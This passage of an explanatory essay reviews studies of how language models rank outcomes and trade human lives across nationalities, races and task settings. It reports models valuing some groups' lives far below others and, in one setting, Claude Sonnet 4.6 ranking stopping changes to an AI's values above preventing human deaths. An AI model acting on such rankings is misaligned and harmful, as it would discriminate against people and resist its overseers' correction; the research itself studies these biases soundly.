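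If he is right, the quick answers may reveal what the model really values, with the reasoning covering it up, or they may be careless, with the reasoning correcting them. We have no reason to favour either explanation without evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. For someone using the model, it matters which kind of answer they will get. An exchange rate measured without reasoning could be a serious warning about a program that sorts emergency calls with one-letter answers, but a poor guide to one that writes a page of analysis first.

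### The same choice inside a different task

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two groups of strangers without giving it some task to do. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects the choice. They gave five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices in five settings. One was the bare question, and in the others the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) before it chose. The experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

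For the part of their study about utilities, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes, including preventing one death in each of seven world regions, winning or owing money, saving animals, a nuclear war and changes to the AI itself. The overall order hardly depended on the task. The correlation between the rankings from any two settings averaged 0.96, because curing a terrible disease ranked above winning a dollar in every setting. But on average across the models, 60.8 per cent of the outcomes had a statistically significant change in rank between at least one pair of settings.

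The rankings of outcomes about human lives changed more between settings than those of most other outcomes. Trhlik and colleagues ranked these outcomes alone and, for each model, compared the two settings that disagreed most. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.71 across models and was 0.42 for the Chinese model Qwen. The setting also changed how models ranked human lives against other things. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked stopping someone from modifying an AI's values above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three settings.

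The exchange rates also varied across the five settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of this gap would appear even if the task made no difference, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. Between two settings, the rates differed by an average factor of 1.55.

The 2.47 isn't comparable with GPT-4o's ten to one, because Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate differently. They set the utility of "no change" at 0 and divide one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 1.0 in one region and 0.8 in another. Their rate is 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25. Under the February 2025 formula with a at 0.1, the same utilities give exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4 lives for one. A small change in their rate can correspond to a large change in the number of lives. If the lower utility rises to 0.9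 in another setting, for example, their rate falls from 1.25 to 1.11, while the rate in lives falls from 7.4 to 2.7.

In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries had better "vibes", more beautiful people or a more interesting culture, among other things. Compared with its own average, every model favoured richer countries more when given the bare question and poorer ones more when writing a video script. So the bare question, which earlier researchers had treated as neutral, shifted the answers towards richer countries. To check whether any change to the question would shift the answers, they tested paraphrases on one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Paraphrasing made a significant difference in 10 per cent of comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37 per cent.

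These results show that a model's choices can still depend heavily on the task after it has reasoned. They don't confirm or refute Mazeika's remark about reasoning, because they don't measure how many lives in one region a model would trade for one in another.

### Does a ranking guide what a model does?

A model could rank nationalities consistently in a questionnaire without the ranking affecting its other outputs. Mazeika and colleagues made a first check by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. This is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but naming a painting is still much like answering a questionnaire.

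Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more demanding test, which first ranked outcomes by the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6 Plus. Some outcomes were lives saved among people of a given nationality or religion, and others concerned animals or political policies. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted choices left out of the fitting with 93.4 per cent accuracy for nationalities and 98.6 per cent for religions, so these models also ranked groups of people consistently.

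Next, each model wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without knowing what was at stake. If the ranking motivated the models, their entries for highly ranked outcomes should have been better.

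Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not write reliably better entries for outcomes they ranked higher. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time when the judges had a preference (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), and it had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time and had a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could tell better work from worse. Consequences could also affect the writing, since entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated consequence when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

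This is good evidence against the idea that a model works harder to save the people it ranks higher. It is weaker evidence about decisions that require choosing between people, since writing an essay doesn't involve allocating anything. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals of requests, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A ranking of nationalities may therefore matter little when someone asks for a translation but a good deal when they ask which charity to support.

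### Low weights and careless choices

Even when a model allocates something, its choices may reflect mistakes as well as preferences. A model that saves group j over group i 75 per cent of the time may have a moderate preference that it applies fairly consistently. Or it may have an absolute preference but answer at random half the time, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Telling these apart takes more varied choices.

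Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and errors together. They let three models play games in which helping the other player or the environment could cost the model money. In one game, for example, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute to a common pot. In simplified form, the utility function they fit is

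U = m · [(1 − s) · own money + s · partner's money] − q · inequality + e · environment

where s is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. A model that contributes little might have a low s, which would be a low welfare weight for the partner. It might also fail to plan beyond the current round, repeat its last move out of habit or sometimes choose at random. Abels and colleagues include a separate parameter for each of these possibilities, so that the estimate of s doesn't have to absorb every bad decision.

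They also gave the models instructions describing 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about their own money, and collected 1,400 plays of each game for every combination of model and instructions. Then they compared the games with 15 choice tasks of the kind economists use to measure people's concern for others and for the environment. Preferences estimated from those tasks didn't consistently predict what the models did in the games, but a function fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

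The partner in these games was a scripted player with no stated nationality, so the experiment didn't test rankings of groups. Its method would still be useful for studying them, because a decision error can look like an extreme exchange rate. If a model has an a of 0.5 and a gap of 0.23 between two groups, but in four questions out of five its answers depend only on the group and not on the number of lives, the fitted a would fall to about 0.1. The exchange rate would then rise from 1.6 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Researchers would report that the model valued one group's lives far less, when the main problem was that most of its answers didn't depend on the number of lives.

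### When many models agree

Consistency doesn't justify a model's ranking, just as the landlord's rent book didn't justify turning Anton away. But Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, even when different companies made them. If capable models from rival companies all ranked nationalities in the same order, that might seem to suggest they had noticed something people had missed.

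Agreement between the models isn't good evidence, because the models aren't independent. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the utilities converge because companies train their models on much of the same text. The newer models also don't all agree. GPT-5 valued white people a twentieth as much as everyone else, while Grok 4 Fast valued the races roughly equally.

Developers can also change a model's ranking. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of American citizens, using profiles drawn from census data, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose as the assembly did. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They warn that the same technique could instil harmful values. A company could use it to make a model weight Americans ten times as heavily as Japanese people, or a tenth as heavily. A researcher who then fitted utilities might find either model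 perfectly consistent, but neither result would be evidence about Americans.

The fitted function still helps predict what a model will choose. For GPT-4o, it predicted 92 per cent of the choices that Mazeika and colleagues had held back from the fitting, compared with about 50 per cent for a function fitted to random answers. A hospital considering using a model to help allocate beds would have good reason to worry about an exchange rate of ten to one, whether or not the model has values in any deeper sense. It should then test the model on the hospital's own cases, in the format the staff will use, changing only the patient's nationality to see whether someone else gets the bed.
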